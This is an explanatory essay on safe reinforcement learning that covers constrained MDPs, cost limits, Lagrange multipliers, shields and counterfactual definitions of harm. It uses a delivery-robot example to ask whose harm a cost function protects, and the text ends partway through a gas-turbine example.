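# Whose harm counts in the cost function of safe reinforcement learning

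## How safe reinforcement learning turns safety into a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Researchers have used it to play board games, control robots and cool data centres. Outside a simulator, the program's errors may hurt someone or break something, and so may the behaviour that scores best. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to prevent this. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives its goal as the highest cumulative reward compatible with a set of safety constraints, during training and after deployment.

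In most work on safe reinforcement learning, being safe means that one number stays below another. The rest of the subject depends on how designers define those two numbers.

### Reward, cost and threshold

The agent is the learning system that chooses actions, together with any machine it controls. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, a description of everything that matters for what happens next. A robot's state might include its position, speed, battery charge and the location of nearby objects. The agent picks an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in every state, and training is a search for a good policy.

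"Good" needs a definition, and the reward supplies it. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that stands for success at the task, and training pushes the agent to make the total as large as possible on average:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over all the ways events could unfold under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

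A designer could put safety into the reward by subtracting points for every collision, but would then have to decide how many. The usual alternative is a separate cost function $c(s,a)$, which gives a number at each step to mark events that the designer calls unsafe. This function can be very crude. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) divides all states into safe and unsafe ones and assigns a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe one. Adding up the costs in the same way as the rewards gives an expected total cost, $J_c(\pi)$. The designer then sets a threshold $d$, also called the cost budget, which this total may not exceed.

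Put together, these pieces form the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which is the standard model of the field. With $m$ cost functions, each with its own threshold, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for each } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Eitan Altman's 1999 book set out the theory, and Achiam and colleagues extended it to neural network policies with thousands of parameters. The definition has barely changed since. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a new training algorithm, starts from the same inequality and calls the set of policies that satisfy it $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$.

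Cost and reward have the same mathematical form here, since both are numbers attached to steps and added up over time. The designer makes one of them "safety" by deciding to cap it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a cost could equally represent resource use.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two routes. The fast route has a reward of 100 and a cost of 40, while the slow one has a reward of 60 and a cost of 10. Each unit of cost is one event that the designer has labelled unsafe, the cost threshold is 25, and there is no discounting.

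Always taking the fast route exceeds the cost limit of 25. Always taking the slow route keeps the expected cost 15 units below the limit, but a CMDP gives no credit for that margin, so the robot can earn more reward by sometimes taking the fast route. If it does so with probability $p$, its expected cost is $10 + 30p$ and its expected reward is $60 + 40p$. The cost reaches 25 at $p = 1/2$. Under the best policy, the robot therefore tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose its route, and earns 80 on average.

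Randomising like this is normal in a CMDP. Altman showed that the best policy may have to choose between actions at random to meet a limit exactly, and the robot example shows that this can happen with a single limit.

The coin-tossing policy is safe by the definition above, even though it produces an average of 25 unsafe events per delivery. Half of the deliveries have 10 and half have 40, which is 15 over the threshold. Some papers use "constraint violation" for a breach of the limit, and others use it for any single step that carries a cost. The robot has no violations in the first sense, because its average stays within the limit, but it has an average of 25 per delivery in the second.

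Whether twenty-five events make the policy a bad one depends on what the events are, which the example has not yet specified. Twenty-five brief wheel slips, for instance, would probably be nothing to worry about.

### What each kind of limit lets through

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety requirement, and a cap on the expected total cost is among the most popular. The weakness of this cap is that safe runs can offset harmful ones. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that stays in its lane "on average", which could still end in catastrophe.

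A chance constraint limits how often the total cost of a run may reach a given level. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), the probability of reaching that level must stay under a chosen figure, say 10%. Chow and colleagues recommend this where failure is a well-defined state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. The constraint does not limit how severe the failures are. A run among the permitted 10% can have a total cost of 26 or 26,000, and the constraint is met either way.

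Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), long used in finance, closes that gap. It is the average cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst tenth. A cap on CVaR limits how severe those runs can be on average, but milder runs within that tenth can still offset an extreme one.

Other limits don't use averages. Some require the total cost of every run to stay under the threshold with probability one, and others require the cost at every step to stay under it. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of limits at every step: the torque in a robot's joints, the distance between a car and its neighbours, the altitude of a drone, and the dose of a drug. Limiting the average would not be enough in such cases, because exceeding the limit once can ruin the joint or injure the patient.

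Applied to the same robot, with the fast route always costing 40 and the slow one always 10, the choice of limit changes the answer a good deal:

| Limit | Condition | Fast deliveries allowed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Average cost at most 25 | 50% | 80 |
| Chance constraint | At most 10% of runs cost more than 25 | 10% | 64 |
| CVaR | Worst 10% of runs cost at most 25 on average | 5% | 62 |
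| Total of every run | No run costs more than 25 | None | 60 |
| Every step | No unsafe event at any step | None, and no slow ones | No delivery |

In the last row, the robot stays at home. The pattern across the rows agrees with Wachi and colleagues, who report that, in general, requirements that must hold with certainty give more safety and usually a lower reward.

A limit on expected cost can be strict. If the cost is 1 on entering a state of irreversible failure and 0 otherwise, then the expected total, ignoring discounting, is the probability of failure, and a threshold of 0.001 allows at most a 0.1% chance of failure. Wachi and colleagues also prove that, more generally, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of visits to such states, so a small enough cap on expected visits also caps the probability. A threshold of 25 does not limit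 this probability, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Putting a price on cost

Writing down a limit does not make an agent respect it. The most common way of enforcing one turns the limit back into a penalty, and lets the training process work out how large the penalty should be. The tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that converts cost into units of reward:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

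For any fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent earns $r - \lambda c$ at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues call $\lambda$ the "price" of violating the constraint. For the robot, the fast route is worth $100 - 40\lambda$ and the slow one $60 - 10\lambda$, so the two are equal when $\lambda = 4/3$. At the best policy, then, one unit of cost is worth 4/3 units of reward. Relaxing the threshold from 25 to 26 gives the same figure, since it raises the reward of the best mix from 80 to $81\tfrac{1}{3}$.

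The robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit if the penalty coefficient is below 4/3, and always takes the slow route if it is above 4/3. Choosing the coefficient in advance is therefore risky. Achiam and colleagues found the same sharp change in a realistic setting, where they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred enormous costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

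Lagrangian methods avoid the guess by adjusting the price during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the threshold and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the learning rate $\alpha$. Suppose the delivery robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, and finds its best route between adjustments. It takes the fast route, exceeds the threshold by 15, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.15. It breaks the limit in this way nine times before $\lambda$ passes 4/3. The robot then switches to the slow route, $\lambda$ drops back to 1.20, the robot returns to the fast route, and it keeps alternating. The average of its policies over many rounds approaches the right mixture of the two routes, but no single policy along the way is that mixture.

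Real training runs have a similar problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described how the multiplier oscillates and overshoots, so that agents break the limit while they learn. They used a method from control engineering to make the multiplier respond to the current excess over the limit and how fast it is changing, as well as to the accumulated total. This helped but did not fully solve the problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) offers another controller for the same oscillation.

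Achiam and colleagues' algorithm instead recomputes the multiplier from scratch at every update and keeps each policy change small, so that the expected cost should stay near the threshold throughout training. In their experiments, it mostly did. On the same circle task, the ordinary Lagrangian method kept roughly to the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Costs then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

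Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they offer safety during training or only once training has converged. A method of the second sort may produce a safe final policy after thousands of unsafe episodes. Those episodes are acceptable in a simulator, but they matter if the agent learns in the real world.

### Replacing the action

The other main way to enforce a limit uses a shield instead of a penalty. A shield is a component that prevents the agent from taking actions that would break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proving that systems behave correctly. The rules are written in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds".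 The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of permitted actions, or sit after it and replace any unsafe action it chooses.

The shield has to look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. By the time the next action would send the car over the edge, it may be too late to brake. The shield's designers therefore supply the rule and a simplified model of the environment, and treat the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. Solving the game in advance yields the set of states from which the system can always avoid breaking the rule. At run time the shield blocks any action that could lead out of that set and allows all others.

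If the delivery robot has a shield with the rule "never more than 25 unsafe events on one trip", and the fast route has no exits, the shield will block the turn onto that route at the start, however much extra reward the route offers. With a Lagrange multiplier, the robot could still take the route if the extra reward outweighed the penalty. A shield's weakness is that it relies on a model, so its guarantee holds only as far as the real environment behaves the way the model assumes.

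Shields also lose their clean guarantees once the rule permits a small risk. A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state, which in an uncertain world may rule out most actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that the classical shield has no perfect replacement when some risk is allowed. In a small example that captures their argument, an agent reaches one of two junctions with equal probability, and each junction offers a harmless action and a disastrous one. The rule allows disaster with probability at most one half, so an agent satisfies it if it would choose the disastrous action at only one junction, but not if it would do so at both. A shield has access only to the path the agent took, which doesn't reveal what the agent would have done at the other junction. If the shield allows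 the disastrous action at both junctions, it fails to keep the system safe, and if it blocks the action at either, it overrules some agent that satisfied the rule.

### Who bears the cost

Someone must define what counts as unsafe before either a shield or a multiplier can be used. The formulas don't supply that definition. They have symbols for states, actions, a policy, a reward, a cost, a threshold, a discount factor and a multiplier, but none for whoever is harmed.

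The delivery robot's 40 units of cost could be 40 scrapes of its casing against the kerb or 40 pedestrians who have to jump aside. In both cases, the best policy tosses a fair coin and earns a reward of 80, and one unit of cost is worth 4/3 units of reward. An engineer who saw only the training curves could not tell which harm the robot was causing.

Papers often name several possible victims when they motivate the problem, then combine them into one cost signal in the CMDP. Achiam and colleagues open with a factory robot arm that might damage itself or the plant around it, or harm people working nearby. In their experiments, the agent incurs a cost for leaving a marked zone or touching a red bomb. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) refers to an agent taking actions that are unsafe "either for itself or for elements of its environment", and lists the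 safety of the agent, the environment and humans as separate concerns.

The protected party of a cost term is the person, group, machine or thing whose harm or damage the term measures. There are five main candidates.

A cost function may protect the machine itself, for example through a torque limit that keeps a robot arm from damaging its joints. It may also protect the mission, which is the task the agent was deployed to complete. A drone that lands undamaged without delivering its parcel has failed its mission. Users are the people the agent serves or carries, such as the passengers of a car or a patient whose dose a program sets. Bystanders are people the agent affects who don't operate, use or oppose it, such as the pedestrians on the delivery robot's fast route. Adversaries are parties whose aims oppose the agent's, including lawful military targets. A designer may leave harm to adversaries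 out of the cost or even count it as reward.

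## Harm, damage and failure: what a cost can stand for

Suppose a child runs out in front of the delivery robot. The robot could swerve off the kerb, break an axle and never deliver its parcel, or it could keep going, knock the child aside and arrive on time and undamaged. Most people would say that swerving is safe and hitting the child is unsafe, but a cost function that counts only damage to the robot assigns a cost of 1 to swerving and 0 to hitting the child.

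The word "unsafe" can refer to at least four things. Harm is a setback to someone's wellbeing or interests, such as a child's broken wrist. Damage happens to objects, such as a robot's broken axle. Failure means the task is not completed. Risk is the chance of any of these, and it can exist even when none of them occurs. A delivery robot that misses a child by a centimetre and delivers its parcel without damage still took a risk.

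An agent can fail without doing harm. Bragg and Habli (2018) point out in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that a learning system's wrong decision need not be unsafe. A robot that takes a parcel to the wrong house, for example, has failed but may not have endangered anyone. An agent can also accumulate a large cost without harming anyone. If the delivery robot's 40 units of cost come from 40 pedestrians jumping aside, all of them may be unhurt, and the cost then measures risk.

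### What safety engineers count

Safety engineers' definitions of these words differ on whether the broken robot counts as harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a handbook for committees that write technical standards. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, reproduces its definition of harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a broken axle and a broken wrist are both harm, with no ranking between them, but a missed delivery is not.

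According to a note in *Safety aspects*, BSI's British edition of the guide, committees can apply the guide to people only, to people and property, or to people, property and the environment. Electropedia's *harm* (2013) keeps the 1999 definition of harm, which began with "physical injury". The current definition drops "physical", so it could cover a child who is badly frightened but not physically injured.

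The guide's first edition defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The standard for medical devices, as quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A product can therefore count as safe even if it occasionally injures people, provided that someone has judged the risk acceptable. The threshold in a constrained Markov decision process similarly sets how much cost is acceptable. But if every event has a cost of 1, the total measures only how often things go wrong, so a bruise and a death count the same unless the designer scales the cost by severity.

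Computer scientists often use a narrower definition. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A robot that breaks its own axle without hurting anyone has a reliability problem, since the paper defines reliability separately as continuity of correct service. The child is part of the robot's environment, so a serious injury to the child would make the robot unsafe, but a grazed knee might not, because it is not catastrophic.

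Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, bases her method of hazard analysis on the much broader idea of a loss, which she defines as anything of value that stakeholders find unacceptable to lose. This can include lives, property and the mission itself. The US Defense Department's definition of a hazard, which Fraunhofer's *Harm* quotes, also covers damage to equipment and "mission degradation" as well as injury to personnel.

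| Definition | Injured child | Broken robot | Undelivered parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, full scope | Harm | Harm | Not harm |
| ISO/IEC, people only | Harm | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Avizienis and colleagues | Unsafe if catastrophic | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Leveson | Loss | Loss, if stakeholders list it | Loss, if stakeholders list it |
| US Defense Department | Counts if "personnel" includes the child | Counts | Counts |

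Under Leveson's broad notion of loss, swerving could cause two losses (the robot and the delivery), while pushing causes one. Her method doesn't require an engineer to weigh these losses equally. But they would count equally in a cost function that adds one unit per loss, and the agent would learn to push.

### Worse off than otherwise

A list of bad outcomes does not show whether the agent caused them. Suppose the child trips and breaks a wrist just before the robot arrives. A cost function that counts injured people near the robot would penalize the robot for an injury it did not cause.

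The usual remedy in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into a formula. It needs a causal model of the situation, a utility function $U$ that measures how well things go for the person, and a default action $\bar a$ to compare with. If the agent took action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

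$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y^*) - U(a,x,y)\} \,\big|\, a,x,y\bigr]$$

Here $Y^*$ is the outcome the default action would have had for the same person in the same circumstances. The model can usually give only probabilities for $Y^*$, so the formula averages over its possible values. Taking the maximum with zero keeps cases where the person ended up better off from cancelling cases where she ended up worse off.

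The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A kill-or-cure treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a cost function that counts deaths rates them equally. If the default is no treatment, the gentle treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. The kill-or-cure treatment harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

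Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Suppose two treatments each raise survival by 30 percentage points. The gentler one has a benefit of 30 and a harm of 0, while the other has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$, where $U$ is utility, $h$ is harm and $\lambda$ is the agent's aversion to causing harm, therefore prefers the gentler treatment for any $\lambda$ above zero.

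The same paper applies the formula to a dosing model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

A designer could get the same behaviour for these two treatments from an ordinary cost function by assigning a higher cost to deaths after the kill-or-cure treatment, but that cost would be right only while the treatments worked as they do now. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on what the agent did and what happened, and they include standard costs and rewards. They prove that for every factual objective, some change in the link between actions and outcomes can make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well for the person, on average, with less harm.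 The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, and it shows that such a change exists but not that such changes are common.

### Three hard cases for the definition

The first difficulty is pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp and kills everyone in it. Rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed the refugees anyway. Simply comparing the outcomes with and without the bombing gives a harm of zero, which is absurd.

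Their solution uses a more careful definition of causation, in which the analyst may hold some facts fixed while changing the action. Here the analyst holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody and takes away the bombing. The refugees then survive, so the bombing caused their deaths. On this definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility ends up below a default level.
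- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If the alternative would in fact have turned out even worse, the action still causes harm, but not "strict harm".

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption differently. They measure harm along selected causal paths, so an analyst can ignore the bombing's effect on what the rebels did. Beckers and colleagues object that the method does not determine which paths to ignore. The reply to this objection compares two cases. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2 from him. In the second, Alice shoots Bob dead, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. The causal structure is the same, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and many would say that she did not in the second. If they are right, no formula that uses only the causal structure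 and the utilities can match both judgements. This is a good reply, but it means that whoever sets up the calculation has to make a moral choice about which paths to ignore.

Omission is the next problem. If Alice keeps her golf clubs, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but it would be odd to say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid counting this as harm by making "no gift" the default action. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default becomes handing over the clubs, and keeping them is harmful. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility for the same purpose. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

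The rule for holding facts fixed can also lead to a mistaken finding of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will kill the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. An analyst can hold fixed that the sharpshooter who was waiting for a rescue never fired, and then imagine the rescue, in which case the soldier lives. By the definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, although no choice open to the officer could have saved him.

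The remaining choice, the baseline, probably matters most for machines. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) recalculates the harm from the two treatments by comparing each with every available option and taking being cured as the default. The kill-or-cure treatment harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it. The gentle one harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and four-fifths of those would have survived the other treatment. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

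Beckers and colleagues also object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is true but less damaging than it sounds, because the agent in *Counterfactual harm* also gives weight to survival. It scores the kill-or-cure treatment at $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment at 0.5, so it would rank no treatment higher only if $\lambda$ were above 3. Richens and colleagues add that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a control group. They treat the default as part of the question, just as asking whether a drug is effective means asking how it compares with some alternative.

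Designers of learning systems also have to choose a baseline for measuring harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a human expert working without the software. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for the probability that a patient does worse than under a reference treatment. They tested this on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had a harm rate of 26.8% and an average outcome score of 6.06. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13.0%, and the average score fell to between 4.90 and 5.70.

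For these patients, the reference was the drug combination the researchers coded as zero, and they give no clinical reason for choosing it. "Harmed" therefore means "did worse than they would have on that combination", which may not be what a patient would care about. The calculation also depends on how closely a patient's results under two treatments would match. No dataset can show this, because nobody receives both treatments at once. Li and colleagues tried three assumptions about it, and the penalty reduced the harm rate under all three.

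### When the crash was coming anyway

A simulator avoids the missing-data problem because it can run the same moment twice. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses this to build counterfactual harm into safe reinforcement learning. It aims to handle situations in which the agent can no longer avoid failure. A truck that starts a training run at high speed, two metres from a wall, will hit the wall whatever it does. Such crashes push the Lagrange multiplier up without limit and disrupt training. Designers usually start every run in a safe position to prevent this, but then the agent gets little practice near danger.

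The method starts from a constraint function $g(s)$, which is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. It uses the worst value of $g$ over a run rather than the sum of its values. The designer also supplies a default policy $\mu$, a simple safe response such as braking hard.

Vaskov and colleagues reject requiring the agent to do no worse than braking on average because, as with any cap on an average, good runs can offset bad ones. Comparing the agent with braking separately in each state it visits is better, but this still averages over chance factors, such as how slippery the road is.

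Their final version makes the comparison under the same luck:

1. The agent drives for a while, and the simulator records every state and random disturbance, including the friction of the road.
2. For each state that the agent visited, the simulator goes back and runs the default policy from there, with the same disturbances, for four or five steps.
3. A trained estimator predicts how bad things would have become after those steps.
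4. The algorithm compares the worst violation under the agent's own policy, $G_\pi$, with the worst violation under braking, $G_\mu$:

$$H = \max\bigl\{0,\; G_\pi - \max\{0, G_\mu\}\bigr\}$$

5. Training adjusts the multiplier to push the expected harm towards zero.

Suppose full braking would still have led to a crash of severity 3. An agent that also crashes at severity 3 has a harm of 0, while one that crashes at severity 5 has a harm of 2. Now suppose that braking would have kept the truck well clear of the wall, with $G_\mu = -1$. If the agent crashes at severity 2, the harm is 2. If it passes close to the wall without touching it, with $G_\pi = -0.2$, the harm is 0. The inner maximum is there for this last case, so that the agent only has to be safe and doesn't have to leave as much room as braking would have.

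Beckers and colleagues have a similar rule for people who cannot do what others expect of them. A waiter expects a tip of $20, but the customer has only $5. If she leaves all $5, she does him no harm. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4, not $19.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one of a rover on a U-shaped track with uncertain friction and one of a tractor parking its trailer. Braking could not prevent a violation for about half of the rover's starting positions and 22% of the tractor's. The table gives results for five of the ten constraints they compared, over 20,000 test starts in each simulation. "Stayed safe" is the share of starts in which the agent broke no limit, among those where braking would have broken none. "Did harm" is the share of agents that did worse than braking would have.

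| Constraint | Rover: stayed safe | Rover: did harm | Tractor: stayed safe | Tractor: did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit, easy starts | 93% | 10% | 91% | 18% |
| Limit on chance of violation, easy starts | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| No worse than braking on average | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Limit on amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Limit on chance of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

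A different harm constraint did best in each simulation. Limiting the chance of harm worked very well for the rover but was unremarkable for the tractor. The researchers say this is because zero harm in the parking task often required exactly the maximum braking force, which their training algorithm rarely tried. An ordinary limit on the chance of a violation also kept the tractor safe in 94% of cases, although its crashes were more severe. The extra simulation added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor. The study did not include shields, so it does not show whether one would have done better.

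The default policy used as the baseline also affects these results. From some starts where braking led to a violation, the trained agents avoided one, for instance by steering. An agent that braked and crashed from those starts would have had a harm of zero even though the violation was avoidable, so a weak default policy makes the measure of harm lenient.

Nobody can get hurt in either simulation. The rover's constraint is its distance from the walls and the obstacle in the middle of the track. The tractor's is its distance from obstacles, with an added penalty for speed that represents the energy the tractor absorbs in a collision. *Do No Harm* therefore improves the answer to whether the agent made things worse, but not the answer to whom it made things worse for. It replaces $U$, which measures how well a person's life goes in *Counterfactual harm*, with a distance to the nearest obstacle.

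### The child and the axle

On the counterfactual account, the robot that pushed the child harmed her if braking would have stopped it in time, because she would have been unhurt. The answer is less clear if the robot was going too fast to stop and would have hit her harder while braking than the push did. The formula in *Counterfactual harm* then gives a harm of zero if braking is the default.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead, too close for its driver, Bob, to react to a warning in time. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the only options are the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob disagrees, saying he could have steered around the stationary car if he had been warned. If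 warning Bob is included as an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

The robot that pushed the child could also have swerved. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* considers every option, so it counts the push as strict harm. That verdict seems right, and comparing the push with more than just braking is an advantage here. That verdict depends, however, on the designers having included swerving among the robot's options. If they programmed the robot never to leave the pavement, the model contains only braking and pushing, and the push looks like the lesser evil.

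When the robot swerves, the child is unharmed but the robot's owner loses an axle and a delivery. Whether this counts as harm depends on whose utility goes into the formula. In *Counterfactual harm*, $U$ is the utility of "the user". If the user is the owner, and braking would have hit the child but left the robot intact, then swerving harmed the user and pushing did not. The damage-counting cost function at the start gave the same perverse result. Beckers and colleagues also allow the utility function to be someone else's view of the person's good. They suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view might be the right one to use. The counterfactual account has a symbol for the protected party, but the designer still has to decide who that party is.

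When a cost stands for damage to a robot, the loss is the owner's, and its size depends on what the owner wanted the robot for. Harm requires someone for whom things can go better or worse, and there is no good reason to think that a delivery robot meets that condition. An engineer can write down a number and call it the robot's utility, but the label doesn't change this. If a stranger smashes the robot, the owner has a claim for compensation. If the owner decides to scrap it, the robot has no interests for this to set back. A machine with experiences or interests of its own would be different, but a torque limit on a robot arm makes sense without assuming that the arm has any.

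Damage to a machine can harm people other than its owner. If a hospital's ventilator breaks down, the hospital has to pay for repairs and the patient using it may die. A cost term for damage to the ventilator would help prevent that death, but only because the patient happens to depend on the machine. The term would have the same value if the ventilator were sitting unused in a cupboard.

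## Costs that protect the machine and its mission

A robot that learns by trial and error makes many of its errors early, and they are likely to damage the robot before anything else. Much of safe reinforcement learning began with this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, open with situations in which "the safety of the agent is particularly important", using an expensive robot as their example. They later add that random exploration may injure or damage the agent, the learning system or "external entities", the only one of the three categories that could include a passer-by.

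Some of the early work is about poor rewards, not physical damage. García and Fernández explain that for many researchers, risk meant that the reward might turn out badly. They repeat an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy earns 311 points on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310 (later rewards are the same for both). A worst-case criterion picks the second policy, giving up one point on average to rule out earning only 44. Neither policy causes physical damage, so the criterion protects the mission or whoever profits from it.

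### Error states, fatal transitions and the way home

The simplest way to describe damage is to list the states that the system must not enter. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call these error states. They define the risk of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $x$ as the probability of ever reaching one:

$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P\bigl(\text{some later state is an error state} \,\big|\, x_0 = x\bigr)$$

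The agent maximises its reward while keeping this risk below a threshold, which amounts to the cost of 1 for irreversible failure described earlier.

Geibel and Wysotzki motivate the idea with a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think the same number should not also reflect the cost of an explosion, for instance when lives are at stake. This is a good reason to have a separate cost, and it concerns harm to people. Their main experiment, however, uses a tank that feeds a distillation column. The agent controls the outflow and enters an error state when the tank's level or the concentrations of two substances leave their permitted ranges. This cost protects the operation of the plant, and whether it also protects the workers depends on what is in the tank.

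An error state also ends the run. This suits the destruction of a machine, because a crashed helicopter can take no further actions, but it suits injuries to other people less well. A delivery robot that knocks over one child can drive on and knock over another, but if the first collision ends the run, the cost of a run can never exceed 1.

An earlier paper by García and Fernández, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), defined error states by damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or any external entity. In four experiments, they counted crashes while parking a car, falls of a balanced pole, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies of a simulated company. Their algorithm starts from the behaviour of a safe but mediocre demonstrator and adds small random changes. It stores the states it knows and, when the current state is too far from all of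 them, treats it as risky and hands control back to the demonstrator's policy. Because the algorithm equates risk with unfamiliarity, it protects whomever the demonstrator was careful with. If the demonstrator always parked within centimetres of pedestrians, the algorithm would treat those states as safe.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to let an agent explore the controls of an industrial plant without damaging it. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the system will avoid a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. When the agent reaches a state it doesn't know, a backup policy takes over and steers it back to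 safety.

They tested this on a simulated gas turbine with two variables, the fuel level $f$ (between 0 and 1) and the humming $h$ of the combustion chamber, which can damage the turbine if it gets too heavy. At each step the agent can change the fuel by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming is then multiplied by $2f$, with a minimum of $f/5$, so it grows whenever the fuel level stays above one half. The reward is

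$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and a transition is fatal if $r < -1$.

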